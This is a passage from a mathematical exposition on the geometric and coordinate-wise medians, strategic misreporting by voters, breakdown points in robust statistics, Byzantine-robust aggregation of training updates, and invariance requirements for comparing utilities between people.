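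As with strategyproof rules, homothety (independence of the unit) follows from translation, which is part of neutrality, if the result stays the same when all the reports shrink towards it. Maskin monotonicity guarantees this for any number of voters, so homothety need not be a separate premise.

### Larger groups

For larger groups, Brady leaves open whether other rules satisfy the three axioms, but considers it plausible that none do if the space has enough dimensions. One obstacle is that the geometric median has no explicit formula for more than four points.

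With an even number of voters, several points can tie as the geometric median, so it is natural to consider rules that return a set of points. The three axioms then no longer single out the geometric median, because the rule that returns every Pareto-efficient point, which here means the whole convex hull, also satisfies their natural versions. The geometric median could at best be the smallest such rule.

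Brady and Chambers (2015), in *Spatial implementation*, prove a result of this form from different axioms. They show that the geometric median is the smallest rule, with respect to set inclusion, that satisfies these axioms. Other rules may also satisfy them, but any such rule must return all the geometric medians, possibly with further points. The theorem allows the number of voters to vary. Maskin monotonicity is central to it, and it does not use anonymity or neutrality, so it does not extend the three-voter result to larger groups.

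### One voter, one unit of force

El-Mhamdi and colleagues find the geometric median ethically appealing because every voter pulls on the result with the same force. This is an advantage over the average, because a voter's pull doesn't grow if they exaggerate their distance from the result or shrink if they move halfway toward it. A minority of colluding voters also cannot move the result arbitrarily far.

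A supporter of the average could object that giving every voter equal force ignores how much each has at stake. A village 100 km from the clinic pulls no harder than a village 1 km away, though its residents have far more to gain from moving the clinic. A defender of the geometric median can reply that the rule uses only reported distances, so if greater distance gave voters more force, they would exaggerate their distance to gain influence.

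The principle is much less useful for choosing between the two medians, because it depends on how one measures force. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show in an appendix that the coordinate-wise median also gives every voter a unit force, if the size of a force is its largest component. For example, a voter to the north-east of the result pulls with force (1, 1), which has an ordinary length of about 1.414 but a largest component of 1. More generally, minimising the total distance in any p-norm amounts to giving every voter a unit force in the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The geometric median is the case p = q = 2.

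So the fairness argument supports the geometric median only if we have already decided that all directions count equally. That is sensible for a map, where neutrality is attractive anyway, but it would be arbitrary for the lake's temperature and depth.

Although all voters pull with equal force, they can gain by lying because that force can move the clinic further in some directions than in others. For example, if the other voters' ropes resist a northward move more than an eastward one, the same unit of force moves the clinic further east than north.

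### A lie that pays

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure a voter's gain from lying as the voter's distance from the honest result divided by their distance from the result after the lie. A rule is α-strategyproof if this ratio never exceeds 1 + α. The size of the gain matters because working out a good lie takes information and effort, and the voter may be caught.

Their simplest example has three voters. A marks (0, 0), B marks a point extremely far to the east, and C wants the clinic at (0, 2). If C is honest, the clinic goes to (0.577, 1), which is 1.155 km from C's ideal point. If C reports (0, 3) instead, the clinic goes to (0.866, 1.5), which is 1 km from C's ideal point.

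This follows from the 120-degree rule. B's rope always points east, and A's rope must make an angle of 120 degrees with it, so the clinic lies on a fixed line from A, 60 degrees north of east. C can move the clinic along this line by changing its report, and an honest report does not put the clinic at the point on the line nearest to (0, 2). The ratio is 2√3/3, or about 1.155, and it is slightly lower when B is at a finite distance.

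If B is due east of A, the coordinate-wise median gives (0, 0), and C cannot improve on it by lying. Removing the reward for lying can still leave an honest voter worse off, since C is now 2 km from the clinic, twice as far as after the earlier lie.

### A large electorate

Suppose 2,000 voters disagree about where to put a clinic near a crossroads, and each voter's rope pulls it toward their ideal point with a force of 1. The ideal points of 800 voters are 1 km east of the crossroads, those of another 800 are 1 km west, and there are 200 each 1 km north and 1 km south. The geometric median is the crossroads. If the clinic moves 1 metre east from there, the ropes of the 400 northern and southern voters tilt and pull it back with a total force of 0.4. If it moves 1 metre north instead, the ropes of the 1,600 eastern and western voters pull it back with a total force of 1.6.

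One extra voter, with one unit of force, can therefore move the clinic up to 2.5 metres east or west but only 0.625 metres north or south. That voter's menu is approximately an ellipse with these half-widths, and the voter can obtain any point in it by reporting that point.

An honest report pulls the clinic towards the voter's ideal point, but usually not to the point of the ellipse nearest to it. In the worst direction, the ideal point lies two metres east of the honest result for every metre north, and a voter whose honest report leaves the clinic 10 cm from the ideal point could have brought it within about 8 cm by lying. The best lie moves the clinic less far north but further east, along the axis on which the other voters are most divided.

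The matrix of these resistances is called the Hessian of the sum of distances. Its eigenvalues are the resistances along its main axes, here 0.4 and 1.6. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the skewness of such a matrix H as the largest value, over all directions x, of

‖x‖ ‖Hx‖ / (x · Hx) − 1

This is zero if the resistance is the same in all directions, and grows as H turns some vectors further from their original direction. In the plane, if the larger eigenvalue is Λ times the smaller, the skewness is

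(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1

For Λ = 4, this is 5/4 − 1 = 0.25, so the distance after telling the truth can be up to 1.25 times the distance after the best lie.

No constant bounds this gain for every electorate. To prove this, El-Mhamdi and colleagues put equal numbers of voters at the four corners of a long rectangle, (±X, ±1). The eigenvalue ratio at the centre is X². As the number of voters grows, the formula gives a gain approaching (1 + X²)/(2X), which is 5.05 for X = 10 and increases without limit with X.

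The main theorem is more encouraging, though it assumes that the other voters' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. For a large enough population, with probability as close to 1 as desired, no single voter can gain by more than a factor of 1 plus the skewness of the Hessian, plus an arbitrarily small margin. This Hessian is the one for the expected distance to a random report, taken at the distribution's geometric median. For a distribution that looks the same in every direction, such as a standard normal, the skewness is zero, so the possible relative gain shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows.

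For dimensions above two, El-Mhamdi and colleagues show only that the skewness lies between the planar formula and Λ − 1, which is a range from 0.25 to 3 when Λ = 4. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about positive definite matrices, shows that the planar formula is exact in every dimension, so the theorem's bound for Λ = 4 is 0.25 in higher dimensions too.

### How much the ratio matters

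The ratio can be large even when the gain is small. In the crossroads example, the menu is 5 metres across, so no single voter can move the clinic further than that by lying. A voter whose ideal point is 1 km away can reduce that distance by at most about 0.5%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice, because a voter needs a very precisely placed ideal point to gain a lot. *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice* (Bailey and Tovey, 2025) proposes measuring the impact of manipulation by the price of anarchy, which is based on the harm to the group rather than the liar's gain.

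The risk is greater when many voters want the same thing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated this with 500,000 vectors drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution with variances c and 1/c. They added 5,000 strategic voters, about 1% of the total, who shared a target chosen because it was likely to make the geometric median easy to manipulate. They searched a grid for the common report that would benefit these voters most. The gain from misreporting grew as c made the distribution more elongated. Their theorem does not cover two dimensions, so the experiment suggests that the pattern holds more widely. It is weak evidence about typical gains, because the target was deliberately vulnerable and a grid search can miss a more effective false report.

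El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn of a vicious cycle. The best lies lean towards the most divisive axis. If everyone lies this way, the reports become more elongated, which increases the reward for lying further. Voters might eventually ignore everything except the most divisive issue. The worry is reasonable, but the simulation does not test it because the other 500,000 voters never react.

### Stretching the map first

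The remedy that El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose is the skewed geometric median. It applies a fixed linear map Σ to all the reports, takes the geometric median, and undoes the map:

fΣ(x1, ..., xn) = Σ⁻¹ GM(Σx1, ..., Σxn)

where GM is the ordinary geometric median. In the crossroads example, Σ can stretch the map east-west by a factor a. The east and west ropes become a times as long, so they tilt less when the clinic moves north, and the northward resistance falls from 1.6 to 1.6/a. Converting back to the original map multiplies the eastward resistance by a², to 0.4a². The two are equal when a³ = 4, or a ≈ 1.587.

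With this stretch, an extra voter can move the clinic 1.57 metres east or west instead of 2.5, and 0.99 metres north or south instead of 0.625. The menu is still an ellipse, but an honest report now brings the clinic almost exactly to the point on the menu nearest the voter, so the 25% gain disappears.

For a fixed Σ, the rule still satisfies anonymity, translation and homothety, because a linear map turns a common shift of the reports into another common shift and leaves a common scaling factor unchanged. It no longer satisfies rotation. If the voters' division turned by 90 degrees, so that 1,600 of them disagreed about north and south, the same stretch would make the eigenvalue ratio 16 and the largest gain a factor of 2.125 instead of 1.25.

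The right stretch also depends on what voters care about. Suppose some mind a kilometre in one direction twice as much as a kilometre in the other, and measure each voter's gain by that voter's own idea of distance. For the original 2,000 voters, the largest gain factors are approximately:

| What the extra voter cares about | Geometric median | Stretched by 1.587 east-west |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions equally | 1.25 | 1 |
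| North-south twice as much | 1 | 1.25 |
| East-west twice as much | 2.125 | 1.25 |

The ordinary geometric median is most open to manipulation when the divisive axis is also the one the voter cares about most, which is probably common in politics. The stretch helps in that case, but it gives voters who care more about north and south an incentive to lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no choice of Σ can remove the incentive for both of two voters whose weightings of the directions are not proportional. The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem as long as the weights apply to its own axes.

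El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable matrix Σ always exists, whether it is unique up to scale, and how to compute it. A town could estimate Σ from the reports, but then each report would influence the stretch as well as the site, and the guarantee for a fixed matrix would no longer apply.

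## Equivariance and resistance to corrupted data in robust statistics

Strategic voters lie to bring the result closer to a point they want. Reports can also be wrong because a thermometer is broken, or because an attacker controls a computer and may only want to do damage. Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are bad, therefore measures how many reports can be arbitrarily wrong before the result can be arbitrarily wrong too.

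### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is m/n, where m is the smallest number of the n reports that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. Suppose five thermometers read 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 °C. If the last one fails and shows 1,000, the average jumps from 12 to 209.2, while the median stays at 12. A larger error would move the average further, without limit, so its breakdown point is 1/5. Two faulty thermometers can raise the median to 14 at most, but three can move it arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 3/5. The coordinate-wise median has the same breakdown point because each coordinate is an ordinary median.

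Other order statistics have lower breakdown points. The k-th smallest of n reports has a breakdown point of k/n or (n + 1 − k)/n, whichever is smaller. For five reports, this is 1/5 for the minimum and 2/5 for the second smallest.

Published breakdown points depend on the convention used. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) uses the largest share of bad reports that a rule can withstand, which is one report fewer than the share needed to break it. By that count the average has a breakdown point of 0, and *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives the median 1/3 for three reports and 0.4 for ten, where the definition above gives 2/3 and 0.5. A third convention adds bad reports to the n good ones instead of replacing any. *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (Liu, Zuo and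 Wang, 2016) uses this convention, which gives the average 1/(n + 1) and the median exactly 1/2.

### Why the notion needs equivariance

A rule that always returns 20 °C never breaks down, but it is useless because it ignores the thermometers. The average of n reports, cut off at −n and n, also has a breakdown point of 1, since with 25 reports, for example, the result always stays between −25 and 25. The cut-off hardly matters for large n, but one bad report among the 25 can still move the result to 25. In the discussion printed with Davies and Gather's *Breakdown and Groups* (2005), Xuming He calls such a construction mathematically legitimate but contrary to the spirit of the notion of breakdown.

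The translation axiom excludes both rules. Davies and Gather argue that comparing breakdown points makes sense only among equivariant rules, and say they know of nothing except equivariance that keeps the highest breakdown point of reasonable rules below 1. Frank Hampel, who introduced the breakdown point in 1968, disagrees in the same discussion. His definition did not require equivariance, and he had in mind correlation coefficients, which have no natural shifts. David Tyler suggests changing the definition instead, so that a rule breaks down when bad data can drive it to the edge of its possible values. A constant rule is always at that edge, so its breakdown point becomes 0.

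There are also good reasons to give up the axiom. Someone who knows that a room is between 0 and 40 °C can restrict the result to that range, so that no number of faulty thermometers can push it outside. Adding phantom votes at zero to the median also makes it more resistant to corrupted reports. With five reports and two phantoms, three corrupted reports are no longer a majority of the seven votes, so the breakdown point rises from 3/5 to 4/5.

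### The limit of one half

No rule that satisfies the translation axiom can tolerate corruption of more than about half the reports. Corrupting two reports can turn either four zeros or four Ls into the profile (0, 0, L, L). A unanimous rule returns 0 for the four zeros and L for the four Ls. Its result for (0, 0, L, L) is at least L/2 away from 0 or from L, so as L grows, the error grows without limit in at least one of the two cases.

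Translation makes the two cases equivalent. Subtracting L from every report turns the four Ls into zeros and the two corrupted reports into −L. So if two bad reports cannot ruin the result for four zeros by moving up, they can ruin it by moving down.

The honest reports need not agree. Hannu Oja, in the discussion of Davies and Gather, writes the argument for any profile of 2k reports:

f(x1 + c, ..., xk + c, xk+1, ..., x2k) − f(x1, ..., xk, xk+1 − c, ..., x2k − c) = c

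Each of the two profiles on the left differs from the honest profile in half of the reports. Their results differ by c, so they cannot both stay near the honest result as c grows.

With five reports, (0, 0, L, L, L) differs from five zeros in three places and from five Ls in two, so three corrupted reports are always enough. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown points of affine equivariant estimators of multivariate location and covariance matrices*, give the exact limit for n reports in any number of dimensions:

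breakdown point ≤ ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is 2/4 for four reports, 3/5 for five and 50/100 for a hundred. They also show that the geometric median reaches it.

Davies and Gather point out that the proof depends on exact copies. Suppose a sample consists of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 and a copy of each, shifted up by λ. Every translation-equivariant rule must break down on this sample as λ grows. If 1.51 + λ replaces 1.5 + λ, the second half is no longer a copy of the first, and someone could design a translation-equivariant rule that doesn't break down. The median breaks down on both samples, so translation equivariance alone doesn't explain why it does. Peter Rousseeuw replies, in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, that breakdown is a worst-case notion, for which one bad sample is enough. In the printed version he adds that the median breaks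 down on the second sample because it is monotone, meaning that raising a report never lowers the result.

### On the line, only the median

Monotonicity does more than close that gap. For an odd number of reports on a line, the median is the only monotone rule that satisfies translation and homothety and reaches the highest possible breakdown point. The proof for five reports is short:

1. By translation, we can assume that the median is 0. Then at least three reports are 0 or less. Raise three of these to 0 and the other two to some large number B. By monotonicity the result does not fall.
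2. The new profile differs from five zeros in only two reports, so its result stays within a fixed bound however large B is. By homothety, though, the result is B times what it is for B = 1. Both can be true only if the result is 0.
3. The original result is therefore at most 0. Lowering reports instead of raising them shows that it is at least 0.

The proof derives anonymity rather than assuming it. With an even number of reports, the same steps show that the result lies between the two middle values.

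Each premise excludes some rule that satisfies the others:

| Premise | A rule that violates only this one |
|---|---|
| Translation | Median of five reports and two phantoms at 0 |
| Homothety | Huber's estimator with a fixed threshold |
| Monotonicity | Huber's estimator with a threshold taken from the data |
| Highest breakdown point | Average |

*Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* proves that both versions of Huber's estimator have the same breakdown point as the median. The version that takes its threshold from the data must fail monotonicity. For example, with a threshold of 1.5 times the estimated standard deviation, it gives 0.939 for the reports 0, 1 and 1.1, but only 0.878 when the last report rises to 1.2. The larger spread raises the threshold, which gives the report at 0 more influence.

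This is the first case where homothety affects the choice of rule. Under strategyproofness, it followed from translation, but here it distinguishes the median from Huber's estimator, which many statisticians would prefer when errors are nearly normal.

### Two colluders among five

The breakdown point is the share of corrupted data at which an estimate can be moved arbitrarily far, but it doesn't measure how far a smaller share can move it. For the geometric median, we can use the balance of pulls from the data points to work out how far a colluding minority can move the result.

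Suppose h honest reporters each report a point within distance r of the truth, a, and c colluders, with c less than h, report any points they like. Let y be the geometric median of all the reports, and suppose its distance D from a is greater than r.

1. All the honest marks lie in a ball of radius r around a. Seen from y, the direction to each of them differs from the direction to a by an angle of at most θ, where sin θ = r/D.
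2. Each honest rope therefore pulls y towards a with a force of at least cos θ = √(1 − r²/D²).
3. The colluders' ropes can resist with a total force of at most c. So h√(1 − r²/D²) is at most c, and rearranging gives

D ≤ r/√(1 − (c/h)²)

For three honest reporters and two colluders, the factor is 1/√(1 − 4/9) = 3/√5, or about 1.34. If the honest reports are all within 1 km of the truth, the result is within about 1.34 km of it, wherever the colluders' reports are. In three or more dimensions, the colluders can achieve exactly this factor when the three honest reports are evenly spaced on the circle where the tangent lines from y touch the ball.

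The bound gets worse as the number of colluders approaches half the reporters. Among 100 reporters, 40 colluders again give a factor of 1.34, 45 give 1.74 and 49 give 3.61, while with 50 there is no bound.

Suppose two colluders join the three villages, whose marks at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) all lie within 1.179 km of (0.833, 0.833). A clinic placed at the geometric median of the five marks cannot be more than 1.581 km from that point. If both colluders mark a site extremely far to the north-east, the geometric median moves to (1.789, 1.789), which is 1.351 km from the point, and the coordinate-wise median moves to (2, 2), which is 1.650 km from it. The colluders can move the average as far as they like by marking a more distant site.

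The coordinate-wise median can do worse in higher dimensions. If the truth is the origin and the honest reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the colluders can move the median to (1, 1, 1) by reporting huge numbers in every coordinate. That is 1.73 times as far from the truth as any honest report, because the colluders can exploit a different honest error in each coordinate.

The factor of 1.34 has a weakness of its own, which is that r depends on the worst honest report. A second bound uses the average distance s of the honest reports from the truth. Moving the result from a to y lengthens the honest ropes by at least hD − 2hs in total and shortens the colluders' ropes by at most cD. Since y minimises the total length, the lengthening cannot exceed the shortening, so

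D ≤ 2hs/(h − c)

For 90 honest reporters and 10 colluders, the result lies within 2.25 times the average honest distance, even if a few honest reports are far off.

### The distance from the average

When all the reports are honest and the errors have no particular direction, the average is often the natural target, and a median is a safer substitute for it. The substitution has a cost even without corruption, but the spread of the reports limits it. For the geometric median m, the proof takes three steps:

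‖average − m‖ ≤ average of ‖xi − m‖ ≤ average of ‖xi − average‖ ≤ root-mean-square distance from the average

The first step holds because the arrow from m to the average is the average of the arrows from m to the reports. The second holds because m minimises the total distance to the reports. The third holds because the average of any list of numbers never exceeds its root mean square. For the three villages, the four quantities are 0.299, 1.115, 1.138 and 1.155 km.

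By the same argument, each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median lies within one standard deviation of the average in that coordinate. Adding the squared differences over the coordinates gives the same final bound.

The bound cannot be improved in general. If 51 of 101 reporters say 0 and 50 say 1, the median is 0, the average is 0.495 and the root-mean-square distance from the average is 0.500. Both medians stay close to the average when reports are tightly clustered or symmetric, and differ from it most when a large minority disagrees with the rest.

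### What affine equivariance costs

Both medians reach the limit of one half, but neither is affine equivariant. Requiring affine equivariance can lower the limit a great deal. Given three points that are not on a line, any anonymous, affine-equivariant rule must return their average. Davies and Gather use this to derive a limit for large groups too. If a third of the reports are at each of (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1.732η, 0), the rule must return (0.577η, 0), so whoever controls the third at (1.732η, 0) can push the result as far as they like by raising η. In d dimensions, the same construction needs only a share of 1/(d + 1).

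This failure can occur even when no reports coincide exactly. *Some notes on location and scatter functionals* (2005) gives smooth distributions in which a share of 1/(d + 1) of the reports moves off to infinity, and the result of every affine-equivariant rule moves off with them. The remaining reports must get ever closer to a few line segments, though.

Davies and Gather explain how the group of transformations sets the limit. Suppose that some transformation in the group leaves a share Δ of the reports where they are, but drives the result away without bound when someone applies it repeatedly. A corrupter can then ignore that share and needs to replace only half of the rest, so the breakdown point is at most

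(1 − Δ)/2

A shift moves every report, so Δ is 0 and the limit is one half. Stretching the map away from a line does not move the reports on that line. For an affine-equivariant measure of the reports' spread, Δ is therefore the largest share of reports on a single line, or on a single flat subspace in higher dimensions. If 40 of 100 reports lie on one line, the limit is 0.3.

Their theorem doesn't cover affine-equivariant rules for the centre of the reports, and in 2005 the exact limit for these had been an open problem for over 20 years. Rousseeuw supplied part of an answer. He assumed that the reports are in general position and that the rule never places its result outside their convex hull, on its boundary or arbitrarily close to it. The limit is then

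⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n

and several known rules reach it. With 25 reports this is 12/25 in the plane, 8/25 in ten dimensions and 1/25 in 24 dimensions, where the only rule left is the average. The limit for rules that satisfy just the translation axiom is 13/25 in every dimension.

### The halfspace median

The best-known affine-equivariant median is the halfspace median, which Tukey proposed in 1975. Each line through a candidate site divides the reports into two sides, with reports on the line counted on both. The site's depth is the smallest share of reports on either side of any such line. The halfspace median is the deepest site, or the average of the deepest sites if several tie. For the three villages, every point of the triangle has depth 1/3, so the rule returns the average, as it must.

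*Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) shows that the halfspace median's breakdown point is at least 1/(d + 1) and can be as high as 1/3 when the reports are symmetric. The explanation for both figures is that a line can separate a very distant site from all the honest reports, so the site's depth is at most the share ε of corrupted reports.

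- In d dimensions, some site always has a depth of at least 1/(d + 1), whatever the reports. A distant site therefore cannot win while ε is below 1/(d + 1).
- If the honest reports are symmetric about a centre, at least half of them lie on each side of every line through it. The centre's depth is at least (1 − ε)/2, which exceeds ε as long as ε is below 1/3.

The two figures are equal in the plane. With a thousand coordinates, the guarantee falls to about one report in a thousand unless the honest reports are roughly symmetric. Donoho and Gasko find that various rules that reject apparent outliers and average the rest are no better, with a breakdown point of at most 1/(d + 1).

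Affine equivariance doesn't guarantee even that much resistance. The Oja median of a set of marks on a map is the point that minimizes the total area of the triangles it forms with each pair of marks. It is affine equivariant because an affine transformation multiplies all areas by the same factor. But according to *Computing the Oja Median in R* (2016), its breakdown point in the plane is 2/(n + 2), so adding two bad reports to any number of honest ones can ruin it.

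### Medians computed after rescaling

Another way to get an affine-equivariant rule is to define the coordinates from the reports. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) describes a method that Chakraborty and Chaudhuri used for the coordinate-wise median and later, with Oja, for the geometric median. In the plane, the method takes three of the reports, uses one as the origin and the lines to the other two as axes, computes the median in these coordinates, and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

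One rule uses three of the reported points to set an origin and two axes, then takes the coordinate-wise median of all the points, using the midpoint when there are two middle values. Suppose the reports are (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4). With the origin at (0, 0) and axes to (1, 2) and (2, 1), their coordinates become (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1.333, 1.333). The median is (0.5, 0.5), which is (1.5, 1.5) in the original coordinates. With the origin at (1, 2) and axes to (2, 1) and (4, 4), the result is (1.4, 1.6) in the original coordinates. The rule is equivariant under every affine map if the choice of three reports is fixed, but that choice affects the result. If the choice depends on who made the reports, the rule is not anonymous.

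A more common method rescales the reports using a robust estimate of the covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. *Highly efficient estimators of multivariate location with high breakdown point* (1991) rescales in this way and then applies an estimator of Huber's type. The result has the same breakdown point as the covariance estimate, so that estimate must itself be robust. One option is the minimum covariance determinant, which uses the subset of a given size, usually a little over half the reports, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Searching through subsets is slow, and *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) describes a fast version that is only almost affine equivariant, which is good enough for most purposes.

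These methods can have breakdown points near one half, while the constructions above need only a corrupt share of 1/(d + 1). The difference depends on how close the honest reports lie to a flat subspace. If they are in general position, the damage to such a rule is finite, but it can grow without limit as they approach a line. Chen and Cherapanamjeri (2023), in *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation*, measure this damage for honest reports drawn from an unknown distribution, assuming only that its variances are finite. They express the error relative to the distribution's spread in each direction. If a share η of the reports is corrupt, the unavoidable part of the error for affine-equivariant rules is of order √(dη), whereas rules without affine equivariance achieve √η when the spread is at most 1 in every direction. With 100 coordinates and one corrupt report in a thousand,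 these are 0.32 and 0.03, apart from constant factors. Once the corrupt share reaches 1/(d + 1), no affine-equivariant rule can guarantee any bound on the error.

Hampel concludes in his comments on Davies and Gather that it is more reasonable in practice to give up exact equivariance, since gross errors often affect single coordinates, as when someone mistypes one number. But outliers don't always show up in single coordinates. Neither a height of 190 cm nor a weight of 45 kg is unusual for an adult, but a record with both probably contains an error, and a rule that checks each column separately will miss it. The choice therefore depends on which kind of error is more likely.

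### Combining updates from many computers

When many computers train a model together, some may be faulty or hostile. Engineers call a computer Byzantine if it may send the server anything. Affine equivariance is too strong a requirement here, because it would practically always force the server to use the average, which a single participant can set to any vector, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues recall.

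Suppose that in one coordinate four sound computers report 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.3, and a fifth reports −100. The average is −19.14, which would change the model in the wrong direction. Three common robust rules all return 1:

- The median takes the middle value.
- The trimmed mean drops the lowest and the highest report and averages the other three.
- Krum scores each report by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, here the nearest two, and returns the report with the lowest score.

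All three satisfy the three axioms, apart from ties in Krum. Homothety matters in practice because multiplying the function that training minimises by ten multiplies every honest update by ten, and the combined update should be multiplied by ten too. A program for the geometric median can violate this axiom slightly by accident. Weiszfeld's algorithm divides by the distance to each report, and if the program replaces very small distances with a fixed minimum to avoid dividing by zero, that minimum does not scale with the reports.

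Other rules give up an axiom on purpose:

| Rule | Axiom given up | What the designer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by each computer's amount of data | Anonymity | Every training example counts equally |
| Shortening the longest updates towards zero | Translation | "No change to the model" is a safe default |
| Centred clipping with a fixed radius | Homothety | A fixed limit on what one computer can do |

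Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centred clipping along with momentum. The rule starts from a centre, such as the previous round's result, shortens each report's deviation from the centre to at most a radius τ, and adds the average of the shortened deviations to the centre. With a centre of 1 and τ = 0.5, the five reports above give 0.96. If the reports and the centre are all multiplied by ten but τ stays the same, the result is 10 instead of 9.6.

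With this rule, no computer can move the result by more than 2τ/n in a round, whatever it sends. A rule that satisfies homothety cannot have such a bound unless the reports have no influence at all, since scaling up the reports scales up the effect of changing one of them. If this rule's centre comes from the previous round, the centre does not move when the current reports shift together, so the rule also violates translation within a single round.

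No rule that satisfies the translation axiom can protect the model once more than half of the computers are corrupt. With 25 computers, the coordinate-wise median withstands 12 corrupt ones, but 13 can move it to any point.

Even below that limit, the median works well only if the computers that aren't faulty roughly agree. Suppose nine of ten hospitals have no patients with a rare disease and report 0 for some coordinate, while the tenth has many and reports 10. The average is 1, but the median is 0. The tenth report has no effect on the median, just as if it came from a faulty computer, and we can't tell from the ten numbers alone whether it did.

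## Reports made on different private scales

In the translation and homothety axioms, the same shift and the same factor apply to every report. That suits thermometers that all read in Celsius, but it may not suit people who say how much they like something. If two people rate a film 7 out of 10, they may not like it equally, and a step from 6 to 7 may mean more to one of them than to the other. When each person's scale has its own zero and unit, a change of scale turns the reports x1, ..., xn into

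λ1x1 + t1, ..., λnxn + tn

with a separate factor and shift for each person. There is then no single t by which the result should move, so the axioms need another form. The usual approach is to let people rate several options and require that the ranking of the options stay the same. This is invariance in the strict sense.

### Two people, two options

A utility is a number that measures how good an option is for a person. Suppose option a gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and option b gives them 6 and 4. The table compares three ways of ranking the options: by the sum of the utilities (which gives the same ranking as the average), by their product, and by the lower of the two.

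| Change to the second person's figures | a | b | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | (6, 4) | a, 11 to 10 | b, 24 to 10 | b, 4 to 1 |
| Doubled | (10, 2) | (6, 8) | b, 14 to 12 | b, 48 to 20 | b, 6 to 2 |
| Raised by 100 | (10, 101) | (6, 104) | a, 111 to 110 | a, 1,010 to 624 | a, 10 to 6 |

Comparing sums means comparing gains with losses. In a move from b to a, the first person gains 4 and the second loses 3. Adding 100 to the second person's figures leaves that loss at 3, but doubling them raises it to 6.

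The ranking by product depends on the ratios between utilities. The first person's utility is 1.67 times as high under a as under b, and the second person's is 4 times as high under b as under a. Doubling the utilities does not change either ratio, but adding 100 to the second person's utilities reduces the second ratio to 1.03.

The minimum depends on who is worse off, so either kind of change can reverse its ranking. Doubling the second person's figures is too small a change to do that here, but multiplying them by 12 would make *a* win, 10 to 6.

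### What can be compared between people

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen built a general framework for such cases. A social welfare functional takes a table of utilities, with one number for each person and option, and returns a ranking of the options. Under an invariance requirement, changes to the table that carry no information must leave the ranking unchanged. The less we can compare utilities between people, the more changes must leave the ranking unchanged, and the fewer rules satisfy the requirement.

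d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, combine these requirements with three conditions, for at least three options and every possible table of utilities:

- **Independence:** the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- **Pareto:** if an option is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it ranks higher.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging the people's columns of utilities leaves the ranking unchanged.

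The rules that meet all three conditions depend on which changes must not matter:

| Changes that must not matter | What people can still compare | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| A separate zero and unit for each person | Nothing | None |
| A separate zero for each person, a common unit | Gains and losses | Sum |
| A separate unit for each person, a fixed zero, positive figures | Percentage gains and losses | Product |
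| One increasing relabelling for everyone | Levels | Rules that look first at one rank, such as the worst-off |
| A common change of zero and unit | Levels, gains and losses | Many, including the sum and rules that put the worst-off first |

The last row corresponds to the translation and homothety axioms, which many rules satisfy. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that these rules are restricted in how they treat inequality. If utilities of (10, 10) are exactly as good as (8, 14), they must also be exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), because changing the zero and unit turns each comparison into the others. A rule therefore can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

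Blackorby and Donaldson (1982), in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*, study two richer kinds of information. On a common ratio scale, everyone's figures may only be rescaled by the same factor, and on a common translation scale, they may only be shifted by the same amount. The sum of square roots suits a common ratio scale. It ranks b above a, 4.449 to 4.162, and doubling everyone's figures preserves this ranking, but adding 100 to each reverses it. The logarithm of the average exponential, which satisfies translation but not homothety, suits a common translation scale.

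### Why separate zeros leave the sum

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove the result for the sum with an argument by the mathematician John Milnor. To see how it works, compare a, worth (10, 1), with an option worth (6, 5), which has the same total:

1. Under the three conditions, reordering the figures within an option makes it neither better nor worse. So we can compare (1, 10) with (5, 6) instead.
2. Each person's zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from the first person's figures and 6 from the second's leaves (0, 4) and (4, 0).
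3. These are the same figures in a different order, so the two options tie.

Option a is therefore exactly as good as (6, 5), which is better than b for the second person and no worse for the first, so a must rank above b. The same steps prove that any two options with equal totals are tied.

A similar result holds for rules that return a number. Fodor, Marichal and Roubens, in *Characterization of the ordered weighted averaging operators*, report that if the scales share a unit but have separate zeros, weighted averages are the only rules that respect unanimity and never fall when a report rises. Suppose three tide gauges read 0, 1 and 5 yesterday and 3, 2 and 4 today. The average rose by 1 and the median by 2. If the first gauge's zero had been 10 units lower, it would have read 10 and then 13. The average would still have risen by 1, but the median would have fallen from 5 to 4.

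Taking the median of the three changes, 3, 1 and −1, gives 1 wherever the gauges' zeros are. But this method ranks one day above another whenever most gauges read higher on the first, so it is majority rule and can produce a cycle with three or more days.

### Separate zeros and units lead back to Arrow

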